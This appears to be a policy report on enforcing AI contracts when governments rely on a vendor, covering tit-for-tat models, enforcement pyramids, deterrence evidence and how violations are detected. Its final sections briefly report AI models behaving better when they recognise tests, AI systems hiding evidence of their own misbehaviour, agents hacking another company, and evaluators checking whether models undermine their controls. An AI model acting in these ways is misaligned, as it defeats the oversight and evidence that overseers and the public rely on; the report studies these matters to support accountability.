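| Firm complies | Firm pays $2m; pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4m; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1m; pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3m; pollution falls by 75 tons |

In any single year, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency cuts pollution by an extra 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. If both follow these incentives, the firm pays $3 million and pollution falls by 75 tons. Both would do better in this prisoner's dilemma if the firm complied and the agency was flexible.

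Repetition offers a way out. Suppose the agency plays "tit for tat": it starts by being flexible, and from then on it is strict in any year after the firm evaded and flexible in any year after the firm complied. Let w be the weight the firm gives to next year's costs compared with this year's. It is below 1 because money later is worth less than money now, and because the relationship might end. In millions of dollars, the firm's long-run costs are:

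always comply: 2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2 / (1 − w)

always evade: 1 + 3w + 3w² + … = 1 + 3w / (1 − w)

When w is above 0.5, complying costs less than evading every year or every other year. Scholz estimated w at about 0.8 for an average industrial company. At that value, a lifetime of compliance costs $10 million in today's money, and a lifetime of evasion costs $13 million.

No sanction in this game would ruin the firm. Tit for tat works because the firm is sure that the agency will turn strict, and the agency is willing to because strictness brings it 25 more tons. Scholz then asked what would happen if the agency had a reason to be lenient, such as political support from industry. If leniency were worth 26 tons or more to the agency, it would do better being flexible whatever the firm did, and the firm would evade every year.

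An agency's need for the firm's product can have the same effect. Suppose being strict would disrupt a service the agency uses, and the agency minds this as much as losing 30 tons of pollution reduction. Strictness towards an evading firm is then worth 45 tons to the agency, compared with 50 for leniency.

But this comparison covers only one year. If one strict year persuaded the firm to comply from then on, the agency would give up 5 tons once and gain 50 in every later year. So a patient agency should still punish a firm that it needs only a little. If the disruption were worth 200 tons, the strict year would leave the agency 175 tons worse off than leniency. It would then need three and a half years of renewed compliance to break even, and the official in charge may have left the job by then.

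### What the pyramid assumes

The case for the pyramid rests on four premises:

1. Firms differ in their motives, so neither persuasion nor punishment works on all of them.
2. The enforcer can tell whether a firm is cooperating.
3. The enforcer has a response it can use for each degree of defiance.
4. The firm believes that continued defiance will end in the top sanction.

If all of these premises hold, well-meaning firms comply when asked, and calculating firms comply soon afterwards because holding out would bring heavier penalties. A government's dependence on a vendor weakens some of these premises much more than others.

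AI vendors, like other companies, presumably have mixed motives. Some would follow a testing rule because their staff believe in it, however much the government needed them. But the government's dependence changes the value of making an example of a firm. Chester Bowles, who helped run US price controls in the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would obey as long as the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. A wartime price office could punish one firm in twenty with little loss, but a government with seven AI suppliers would lose a seventh of them by excluding just one.

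Scholz treated slow discovery as a longer gap between rounds of the game. If the agency needs two years to learn what the firm did, w falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If it needs four years, w falls to about 0.41. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so evasion serves the firm better than cooperation, even though the agency always retaliates eventually. A vendor that controls the evidence can lengthen this delay.

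An enforcement pyramid needs a usable response at every step, but many British regulators used to have little between a warning letter and a criminal prosecution. The Hampton review of 2005 recommended more advice, fewer routine inspections and tougher penalties for persistent offenders, and the Macrory review of 2006 recommended a wider range of sanctions. The Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 then let ministers give regulators the power to impose fines, order a firm to stop an activity or accept a binding promise to put things right, all without a prosecution. The legal scholar Hodges describes a broader shift among UK regulators from deterrence to responsive regulation. The EU's AI Act also gives the European Commission intermediate steps, including fines, short of withdrawal from the market.

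The US Department of Energy's contract clause for large language models also looks like an enforcement pyramid. Comparing the harm to the agency with the harm to the vendor shows the problem.

| Step in the Energy Department's clause | Harm to the vendor | Harm to an agency that relies on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice | Almost none | Almost none |
| Corrective plan | Cost of the repair | Little |
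| Withheld payment | Price of the affected work | Little |
| Poor performance record | Weaker bids for later contracts | Little at first |
| Suspended functions | Lost use and reputation | Those functions stop |
| Termination | Loss of the contract | The service stops until a replacement is running |

Most of the steps an agency can take easily are ones a vendor can ignore, especially if it supplies the model for less than a dollar. A record of poor performance is the most promising exception. It could cost the vendor significant money without interrupting anyone's work, unless other agencies need the vendor so badly that they overlook the record.

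Ayres and Braithwaite describe another cheap but painful step, having the offender help punish itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded Gulf Oil and the stockbroker E. F. Hutton to pay independent lawyers to investigate their misconduct and publish reports on it. An AI vendor could pay for a similar investigation while its model kept running. But firms agree to such terms because they expect something worse if they refuse.

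A government's dependence on a vendor does the most damage to the enforcement pyramid by weakening the vendor's belief that the government can impose the top sanction. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that firms are unlikely to take account of a maximum penalty that the regulator lacks the political capacity to deliver. They had in mind the limits set by public opinion, courts and politicians, but an agency that cannot do without a product is in much the same position.

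Escalating gradually makes the top sanction even harder to use. Langbein and Kerwin showed in 1985 that a rational firm will often put off complying, because negotiation delays its costs and may win it concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite answered that a firm which stalls will move up the pyramid and face heavier penalties and more inspections. That works if the top sanction is as easy to use next year as it is today. An AI vendor whose model spreads through an agency month by month gains from every warning, deadline and revised plan, because termination becomes more disruptive in the meantime. Scholz's model similarly implies that a firm has less reason to cooperate now if it expects cooperation to stop being worthwhile later. Giving a vendor plenty of time is fair, but an agency that is becoming more dependent may need to set short deadlines.

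### The deterrence trap and the compliance trap

In 1981 the law professor John Coffee described what later writers call the "deterrence trap". Because regulators catch few corporate offences, a fine large enough to make offending unprofitable may be more than the company can pay. Its employees and creditors would then suffer for something they did not do. The largest AI vendors could pay most fines, but excluding them would also hurt bystanders, in this case the officials who use the model and the public they serve.

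Parker's *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006) studied how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) worked around this problem when it pursued price-fixing cartels between 1997 and 2003. Parker examined four major cases and interviewed 37 ACCC staff and 21 specialist lawyers about the regulator's enforcement generally. The fines were too small to deter. The cartels' estimated profits were more than twice the penalties in a case about electrical transformers and over 50 times the penalties in one about fire protection.

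Companies settled anyway, mainly because of the investigation and the publicity. The freight company TNT, for instance, settled in an afternoon. The ACCC first asked for A$23 million and accepted A$6 million. An interviewee with inside knowledge recalled at least one newspaper story a week during the case, and said that distracting managers from their work cost far more than the lawyers did.

This success created what Parker calls the compliance trap. By treating cartels as morally wrong, the ACCC made its small fines hurt more. But many business people did not think they had done anything very wrong, and they regarded the publicity as unfair. Large companies that feel this way lobby politicians to restrain the regulator. A regulator without political support can condemn offenders and risk losing its powers, or go easy on them and achieve little. When a new chairman took over the ACCC in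 2003, he promised "no trial by media".

Parker chose four cases that the people involved considered successes, so less successful regulators probably fall into the trap as well. Her interviews are good evidence of how the trap works, but they cannot show how much compliance the ACCC gained or lost.

The trap matters for AI because publicity and burdensome investigations are the obvious substitutes when a government depends on a vendor too much to use its top sanction. Neither interrupts an agency's service, but both need political backing, and a vendor that ministers regard as vital to the country's technological lead is well placed to get that backing withdrawn.

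### What the Australian survey found

In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) observed that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. They distinguished a "tit for tat" version, in which the regulator answers each move by the firm in kind, from a "restorative justice" version, which relies more on dialogue and repairing harm.

In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) used a postal survey that 999 large Australian businesses answered in 2004 and 2005 to examine whether a company's opinion of the ACCC affected its behaviour. Some businesses saw the regulator as threatening and others did not. A minority saw it as both strong and fair, as Ayres and Braithwaite would have wanted. Companies that saw it as a threat managed their compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as strong and fair did better still and had more favourable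 attitudes to complying.

This supports the theory only modestly. The companies were describing themselves, and one that already takes the law seriously may be more inclined to think the regulator fair. Parker and Nielsen also concluded that a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its view of the ACCC. If that holds for AI vendors, a developer's compliance may depend more on how well it is run than on how strong the enforcer is.

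Regulators do not always use the pyramids they have. *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation* (Welsh, 2009) found a gap between the theory and how Australia's corporate regulator used its civil penalties. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) argued more broadly that a regulator has to respond to much more than whether a firm complied, including the firm's attitudes, the institutions around the regulator, how its tools interact, and its own performance. One of the paper's examples is a government department that deployed staff and resources so inflexibly that it struggled to adjust its inspections. Dependence on a supplier would fit on the paper's list, since it is a fact about the enforcer's own situation that the firm's conduct does not reveal.

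Braithwaite proposes dealing with powerful companies through a "pyramid of networked escalation". A regulator that is too weak to escalate alone brings in others, such as other agencies, campaign groups or foreign regulators, and adds more if the company still refuses. He and Ayres had already proposed "tripartism", which gives public interest groups a role in enforcement. The ACCC did something similar when it pushed industry associations to teach their members competition law. An agency that depends on a vendor too much to terminate its contract could pass its evidence to a state attorney general who does not use the vendor's model. This helps only if the evidence shows a breach of a law that the attorney general enforces, and evidence of a breach of contract often does not show that.

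Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* also lists newer studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime.

### Whether a weak top weakens the bottom

If the top sanction in an enforcement pyramid would hurt the enforcer, the lower sanctions can lose force too. Suppose an agency discovers a violation that would cost the vendor $30 million to fix, and sends a written notice. If the vendor ignores the notice, the agency will withhold $5 million. If the vendor still refuses, the agency may exclude it, which would cost the vendor $400 million.

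A vendor that puts the chance of exclusion at 20% expects to lose $85 million by ignoring the notice ($5 million plus 20% of $400 million), so it makes the repair. If the agency becomes more dependent and the vendor lowers its estimate to 5%, the expected loss drops to $25 million and the vendor ignores the notice, even though its wording and the $5 million have not changed.

This happens only when the penalties below the top are too small to work by themselves. If the agency were certain to impose a $40 million fine, the vendor would make the repair after the first notice, whatever it thought about exclusion. European regulators may be in that position, because a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover could exceed the cost of many repairs, but a US agency that can withhold 42 cents is not.

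The argument is so far mostly theory. Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law and found a group with enormous powers, such as taking over banks or shutting down oil rigs, that hardly ever used them or prosecuted anyone. This fits the idea that a big threat lets a regulator rely on persuasion. But the study could not measure which agencies achieved their goals, so the agencies that rarely used their powers may have been ineffective.

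A regulator may manage without a real top sanction as long as firms believe it has one. In a 1984 study of British water pollution inspectors, Keith Hawkins found that the fines behind their threats were trivial. The inspectors kept their authority by making prosecution seem inevitable and by dwelling on the humiliation of a court appearance. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in the United States, where companies are more willing to sue. It would be even harder to fool an AI vendor that can see from its usage records how heavily an agency relies on its model.

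In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal called his own agency "a toothless tiger" because of gaps in some of its powers. Its other powers were still very large, and Ayres and Braithwaite also asked whether broadcasters would now take those less seriously. They had no data on this and called for research. There is better evidence that credibility can spread when a regulator acts, since Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a fine on one plant made the regulator more credible to other plants too.

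None of these studies examined an enforcer that depended on the offender's product for its own work. A direct test would compare how quickly vendors respond to the same kind of notice from agencies with and without a replacement model running. The Energy Department's and GSA's clauses could eventually supply the data if agencies recorded and published their notices.

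## What studies of inspections and fines show about deterrence

No study has yet measured how AI vendors respond to penalties from a government that depends on them. But economists and criminologists have measured for decades how factories and other businesses respond to inspections, fines and bad publicity, and a few of their studies separate the effects of each.

### Why firms comply when fines are rare

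The compliance condition p × q × S ≥ G is a version of the standard theory of deterrence, which comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker argued that catching offenders is expensive, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. A government could therefore inspect half as often, double the fines and deter the same offences for less money. Becker added that this depends on attitudes to risk, because offenders who enjoy a gamble respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its size.

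Polluters seemed to comply more than the model predicts. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that US regulators seldom inspected factories, rarely punished the violators they caught, and set fines that were low compared with the cost of complying. Most firms obeyed the rules anyway. Economists call this the Harrington paradox.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, counted 423 violations of limits on two common water pollutants at large American paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Regulators imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000, or about $2,700 per violation. Yet only about 2% of the mills broke their limits in an average month.

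Harrington's explanation was that regulators treat firms according to their record. Suppose a regulator keeps a lenient list and a strict list. It moves a firm to the strict list when it catches a violation, and back to the lenient list after a year of compliance. Complying costs the firm $10,000 a year. Violating costs it $7,000 a year in expected fines on the strict list, but only $500 on the lenient list, plus a 20% chance of being moved to the strict one. Violating is cheaper on either list, so a firm that considered only the current year would never comply. But a year of compliance on the strict list is followed by an average of five years on the lenient one, which lowers the firm's average cost to about $2,100 a year. The firm therefore complies whenever it is on the strict list. It still violates in five years out of six, so the theory explains some compliance but not a firm that rarely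 violates.

Other economists have suggested that regulators overlook violations at one plant in exchange for compliance at another, or treat firms more leniently if they report their own violations. Some managers may obey because they think they ought to. Firms that cannot control their emissions exactly may also aim well below the limit to be safe, and American paper mills discharged only about half the organic waste their permits allowed. A fine can also cost a firm more than the sum it pays, because of legal fees and damage to its reputation. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated that a dollar of fines for air pollution may cost an American plant close to $3.

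The paradox may also be smaller than it looks. The economists Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle examined Norwegian enforcement records and found that minor violations, which seldom led to a penalty, were very common, while serious violations, which could bring harsh punishment, were rare. This is roughly what Becker would have predicted.

The explanations have different implications for a government that depends on a vendor. A vendor that leaves itself a margin for error may keep doing so even if the government cannot punish it, but Harrington's strict list works only if the regulator really is much harsher to firms on it than to other firms.

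### More inspections or more penalties

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested whether more inspections would reduce pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator there could close plants or cut off their utilities, but had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for extra inspections and left inspections of the other 479 unchanged. Each chosen plant received a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter.

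The experiment more than doubled inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors were already concentrating on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, visiting them as often as ten times a year while visiting half of all plants less than once a year. The extra, randomly assigned visits found fewer extreme violators. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. A likely reason is that finding a moderate violation does little to deter a plant if the regulator reserves its costly punishments for extreme ones. In terms of the compliance condition, the experiment raised p mostly where q was low.

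Shimshack and Ward studied the penalties themselves. Their data cover 217 mills under 23 state and federal authorities. The mills had to report their emissions every month whether or not an inspector came, so the data include unpunished violations. In their main analysis, they used about 33,000 monthly readings from 1990 to 1996 to estimate how a mill's chance of a violation changed after the authority had fined it, or any mill in its state, during the previous year. They adjusted for inspections, the season, local conditions and each mill's usual record.

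A fine reduced the chance of a violation across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this reduction came from general deterrence, the effect on firms that see a penalty, rather than specific deterrence, the additional effect on the firm that pays it. General deterrence alone reduced the chance of a violation by 64% in the first year and 27% in the second.

A $48,000 fine on one mill could change the behaviour of all its neighbours because, where fines are rare, they can learn a lot from each one about how strict the regulator is. Suppose a mill thinks its regulator is equally likely to be strict, fining 20% of violations, or lax, fining 2%. It then estimates its own chance of being fined for a violation at 11%, halfway between the two. If it sees the regulator fine a neighbour's violation, it should consider a strict regulator ten times as likely as a lax one,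 and its estimate rises to 18%. If it sees a violation go unpunished, its estimate falls only to 10%.

The 44 formal orders and notices that authorities issued without a fine had no detectable effect on compliance. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an extra fine, and the benefit faded after a year. The Energy Department's contract clause for AI begins with a written notice of this kind, which on this evidence will achieve little unless the vendor expects a serious penalty to follow.

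The paper-mill result rests on only 24 fines, and just eight of the 23 authorities imposed any. An authority that starts fining mills may also be getting tougher in other ways, for example by threatening managers privately, and the estimated effect of the fine would then include the effect of those threats. Firms also differ in how they respond. *When and Why do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that enforcement improved compliance with air pollution rules at 116 mills between 1979 and 1990, but that pulp mills responded less to inspections than other mills.

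### Larger fines and escalating ones

The paper-mill fines ranged from $500 to $600,000, but their size seemed to matter much less than whether there was a fine at all. Shimshack and Ward estimated that a 1% larger fine reduced violations by a further 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce them by about 7%. This is weak evidence about size, because the estimate also reflects the jump from no fine to some fine. Still, it is consistent with mills treating a fine mainly as a sign of what the regulator was willing to do.

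The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses something like Harrington's strict list to enforce air pollution law. It labels the worst and most persistent offenders "high priority violators", and a plant can lose the label only by correcting every outstanding violation. The 2018 draft of the study by Blundell and colleagues shows how differently the EPA and state agencies treated plants in a typical quarter between 2007 and 2013. The average fines in the table include plants that paid nothing.

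| Status of plant | Chance of an inspection | Chance of a fine | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | 0.15% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | 2.75% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | 11.9% | $8,050 |

The study covers 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting industries. It infers from each plant's decisions how much the plant dislikes fines, inspections and the "high priority violator" label compared with paying for cleaner equipment. For instance, if plants usually put off investing while they are regular violators but invest once they become high priority ones, the harsher treatment must be worth avoiding. The average plant minded the label itself about as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter.

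The published version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses these estimates to simulate other policies. In its simulations, damage from pollution would rise by 164% if regulators stopped escalating fines but collected the same total. To keep pollution at its original level without escalation, they would have to collect 519% more in fines. Escalation requires less in fines because plants that can easily fix their problems do so while fines are low, and the threat of high fines leads most of the others to comply, so few remain in violation long enough to pay the high fines.

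Increasing the harshest penalties had much less effect. In the 2018 draft, doubling fines for high priority violators reduced pollution damage by only about 3%. Replacing the escalating penalties with fines equal to the full damage from each violator's extra pollution would have reduced it by 13%, but average fines would have been 182 times as high.

These figures come from a model, and no regulator has tried the alternatives. The model assumes that plants correctly predict how regulators will treat them. But it supports the enforcement pyramid on an important point: a regulator that dislikes punishing can punish less by escalating. It also shows that the EPA's threat was believable because the agency regularly used the penalties at the top of this scale, with high priority violators paying a fine in about one of every eight quarters.

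### Publicity

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, began issuing a press release whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000 for violations. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. The cutoff helps separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine itself. A workplace fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If other employers nearby behave better after the $41,000 fine than after the $39,000 one, publicity is the most likely reason.

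Johnson (2020) used this comparison in *Regulation by Shaming* and found that publicity led other workplaces to comply much better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The trade magazine ProSales puts the improvement at 73%.

The evidence suggests that employers mainly worried about their own workers, who could make trouble after reading about the company in the local paper. This limits where the result applies. The American Economic Association's research summary says that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect, although workers at companies such as Google now publicise bad practices themselves on social media.

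### Why reviews find weaker effects

Reviews of the whole literature are much less encouraging than these individual studies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of how laws, inspections and punishments affect corporate offending. It grouped similar studies and calculated 25 average effects, of which 16 pointed towards deterrence but only four were statistically significant. Punitive sanctions had no consistent effect on individuals or companies.

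Combinations of measures did somewhat better. Across six studies of companies, the correlation between combined measures and better behaviour was 0.11, which would account for only about 1% of the differences between companies. Those studies compared companies at a single time, so they cannot show that the measures came before the good behaviour. *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016), a follow-up, used 80 effects from 58 studies. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy, a category that includes inspections, had a significant deterrent effect. Schell-Busey and colleagues thought the results fitted Braithwaite's responsive regulation.

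Such averages might not show a real effect of punishment. One reason is that regulators punish the worst firms, so punished firms tend to look worse than others. In the paper-mill data, mills that had received a formal order appeared more likely to violate afterwards, but the link disappeared once Shimshack and Ward allowed for each mill's usual record. General deterrence can also hide the effect. If a fine improves every mill in a state, a researcher who compares the fined mill with its neighbours will find almost no difference and may conclude that the fine failed.

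But these problems do not fully account for the reviews' results. Simpson and colleagues found that estimates of deterrence tended to be higher in studies with weaker designs, so better methods would not necessarily make punishment look more effective. The 25 averages also combine very different offences and penalties, and most are based on fewer than ten studies. It is reasonable to conclude that fines can deter strongly in some settings, but not to assume that they will in a new one.

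### Fines on technology firms

The closest precedent for AI is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. European regulators imposed fines of about €1.2 billion in 2025, nearly the same as in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026). Reported data breaches rose by 22% in the same year. The rise could reflect more attacks or more honest reporting by companies, so it does not show that the fines failed.

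The largest fines can take years to become final. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon in March 2026. The court agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but the regulator had to reconsider the case because it had not assessed whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently, or considered its full range of other remedies. For a company with good lawyers, the probability that a penalty is carried out has to include the chance that a court upholds it.

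A €50 million GDPR fine against Google in 2019 seems to have temporarily affected other firms. The number of trackers on websites fell after the fine and later rebounded, according to the French business school HEC Paris. The underlying study, *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2026), followed 294 online publishers, some subject to the law and some not, from May 2017 to December 2019. The effect of fines on paper mills similarly faded in the second year. But the fall in trackers followed only one fine and could easily have had another cause.

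Comparisons between countries also suggest that enforcement matters more than the text of the law. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports on research in ten jurisdictions. Brazil, India, Singapore, South Korea and South Africa all require consent for tracking, much as the GDPR does, but websites there track users far more than websites in Germany and Spain, the only two places the researchers rated as strong enforcers. The countries differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) reaches a similar view by legal analysis. It blames widespread violations in online advertising on a lack of enforcement and argues that high maximum fines need "a credible chance of enforcement" behind them.

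*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) shows how quickly researchers can run out of cases to compare. National regulators began enforcing the law at different times, but too few countries stayed without enforcement for long enough to compare early enforcers with late ones. The early enforcers may also have had more capable regulators or more complaints. The study therefore describes the timing of enforcement but does not claim to measure its effect.

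### How far the results apply to AI vendors

AI vendors should learn of penalties against their competitors at least as easily as paper mills did. A mill had to notice that the state had fined a competitor, whereas a large public fine on OpenAI or Google would be widely reported. The exception is unannounced contract penalties, such as withheld payments.

It is less clear what the vendors would learn. A mill could assume that the regulator would treat it much like its neighbour, but an AI vendor knows that the government may depend on it more than on the company that was punished. If an agency drops a model that few of its staff use, the developer of the model they use every day has little reason to worry.

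Vendors learn less from a rival's penalty when the government also punishes companies over political quarrels. Suppose a vendor is as unsure about its enforcer as the mill in the earlier example, and political quarrels add 30 percentage points to the chance of a penalty, whether the enforcer is strict or lax about ordinary violations. When the vendor sees a rival punished, its estimate of the chance of a penalty for an ordinary violation rises from 11% to only 13%, compared with 18% for the mill. The vendor may conclude that it should avoid quarrels with politicians, which does nothing to improve testing or incident reporting.

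Unlike a fine, exclusion also reduces the number of vendors. A state that fines a paper mill still has just as many mills, but a government that excludes one of five AI vendors depends more on each of the remaining four. Excluding one vendor shows that the government is willing to do so, but it also makes excluding another harder. General deterrence could therefore be weak, or the remaining vendors could even be less deterred than before.

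None of the regulators in the main studies relied on the products of the firms they punished, so the results apply best to enforcers in a similar position, such as state attorneys general. The air pollution data may show how regulators treat suppliers that are hard to replace. Electric and other utilities caused far more damage than the other industries, but their fines were not correspondingly high. Blundell and colleagues took this as a sign that the EPA finds it difficult to fine utilities in proportion to their pollution. They did not test why, but possible reasons include the public's need for electricity and the utilities' political influence.

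The finding that the size of a fine matters little would be dangerous to apply to AI. The largest fine in the paper-mill data was $600,000, and a mill's gain from a month of excess pollution was probably modest. If an AI developer saves $50 million by skipping tests, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation will not deter it through money alone, however reliably the state collects the fine. A small fine could still work as a warning of larger penalties, but only if the law provides for them.

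Escalation looks more promising, because it is most useful to an enforcer that dislikes imposing penalties, as a government that depends on a vendor certainly does. But the EPA could keep raising fines on a plant without losing anything it used, whereas an agency that terminates an AI contract loses the model. Escalating through larger fines would be closer to what worked for the EPA than escalating to termination.

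Publicity could also deter AI vendors, which compete hard for a small pool of researchers and would not want to lose them. But OSHA's press releases told workers about dangers to themselves, and an AI company's staff may care less about a late incident report to a regulator. AI companies also get so much press already that one more critical story may make little difference.

Statistics are unlikely to settle these questions for AI vendors. If five vendors broke a rule as rarely as the paper mills did, in about 2% of months, they would commit about eight violations in total over seven years. If a fine halfway through reduced violations by two-thirds, there would be about four violations before it and one or two after. But even if the fine had no effect, there would be about a one-in-five chance of two or fewer violations in the second half. Researchers will have to study individual cases closely,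 including what a vendor expected before it broke a rule and what its rivals changed after the penalty.

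## Finding violations when the vendor holds the evidence

The American paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied had to report their discharges every month, and an inspector who doubted a report could take a sample from the pipe. An agency that buys an AI model can check much less. It sees the answers its own staff receive, but the vendor keeps the training records, test results, earlier versions of the model and often the logs. This information dependence lowers p, the chance of detection, so even an enforcer eager to punish may never learn of a breach.

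### Why a breach is hard to prove

Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, a tester may need many attempts to find a rare fault. Suppose a model reveals someone's personal data once in 1,000 conversations. A test of 100 conversations has a 90% chance of finding nothing, and the tester would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If agencies hold a million conversations with the model each month, it will reveal personal data about 1,000 times each month.

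Vendors also change their models, sometimes only by rewriting the hidden instructions given to a model before each conversation. If an agency records bad answers in March and the vendor updates the model in April, the agency cannot repeat its test, and only the vendor can run the old version to settle a dispute. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told a conference in October that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She also warned that testing a model without the software around it may miss that software's effects.

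A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did, because engineers had deliberately given them software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An AI model can learn in training what tests look like without its developer intending it, so the vendor may honestly report good results that do not hold in ordinary use. An agency can make its tests harder to recognise by copying real requests from its own staff, but another company may hold the record of those requests.

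An agency that uses Claude through Palantir's software might find that Palantir has the log of what staff asked and Anthropic has the log of how its safety systems responded. Tillipman expects main contractors to require their AI suppliers to cooperate with audits. That would help the contractor more than the agency, which would still have to ask the contractor for the evidence.

Even complete logs can be misleading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to hide evidence of their own misbehaviour. It advised developers to protect their recording tools as carefully as any other security-critical system.

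Some violations never show in the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Other violations concern the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. An agency cannot question a chatbot to find out whether the developer followed its own safety framework.

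### What government testers can see

The US government's testers see more than its buyers do. The Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and the government renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI can test models before their public release, and by May it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

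The Commerce Department says these tests aim to assess what frontier models can do and to improve AI security, but to enforce a contract, a contracting officer needs to know whether the vendor kept its promises. According to Tillipman, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they implemented a new executive order. Testing continued, so federal officials could still learn of a problem, but outsiders such as a state attorney general or a rival vendor could not.

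The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The draft had asked for 90 days, and technology leaders objected. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and a developer can legally refuse, though OpenAI said within days that it would take part. The 30 days also end before most customers have used the model. Early access may reveal that a model is dangerously good at hacking, but it won't reveal violations that happen later, such as the vendor missing a reporting deadline six months after release.

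Buying agencies can do little to fill the gap. Tillipman points out that they generally lack the expertise and test environments to assess an advanced model's hacking ability themselves. CAISI agreed in March to help GSA evaluate the models on USAi. An official without such help has to ask the vendor what the evidence means and may come to see the problem as the vendor does, an effect scholars of regulation call informational capture.

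### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions.

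Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, EconoTimes reports that it can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and that it decides which information belongs in those categories. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But METR has less power than those examiners, because it can only publish, while they report to a government body that can punish the bank.

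METR's earlier terms were much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but readers know this only because the review appeared. If a company does veto a review, readers may never find out.

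OpenAI named four "embedded assessors" on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the company's tests for faults such as deception. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

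| Evaluator | What can be redacted, and by whom | Who can block or delay publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic: any part | Anthropic could veto the review |
| METR inside Anthropic since October | Anthropic: information in agreed categories | Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | OpenAI: confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for a delay, and can limit the use of what employees said |
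| Transluce inside OpenAI | OpenAI: intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can ask for a delay, and bars results on models it uses only internally |
| CAISI | The government | Administration officials halted public reporting in June |

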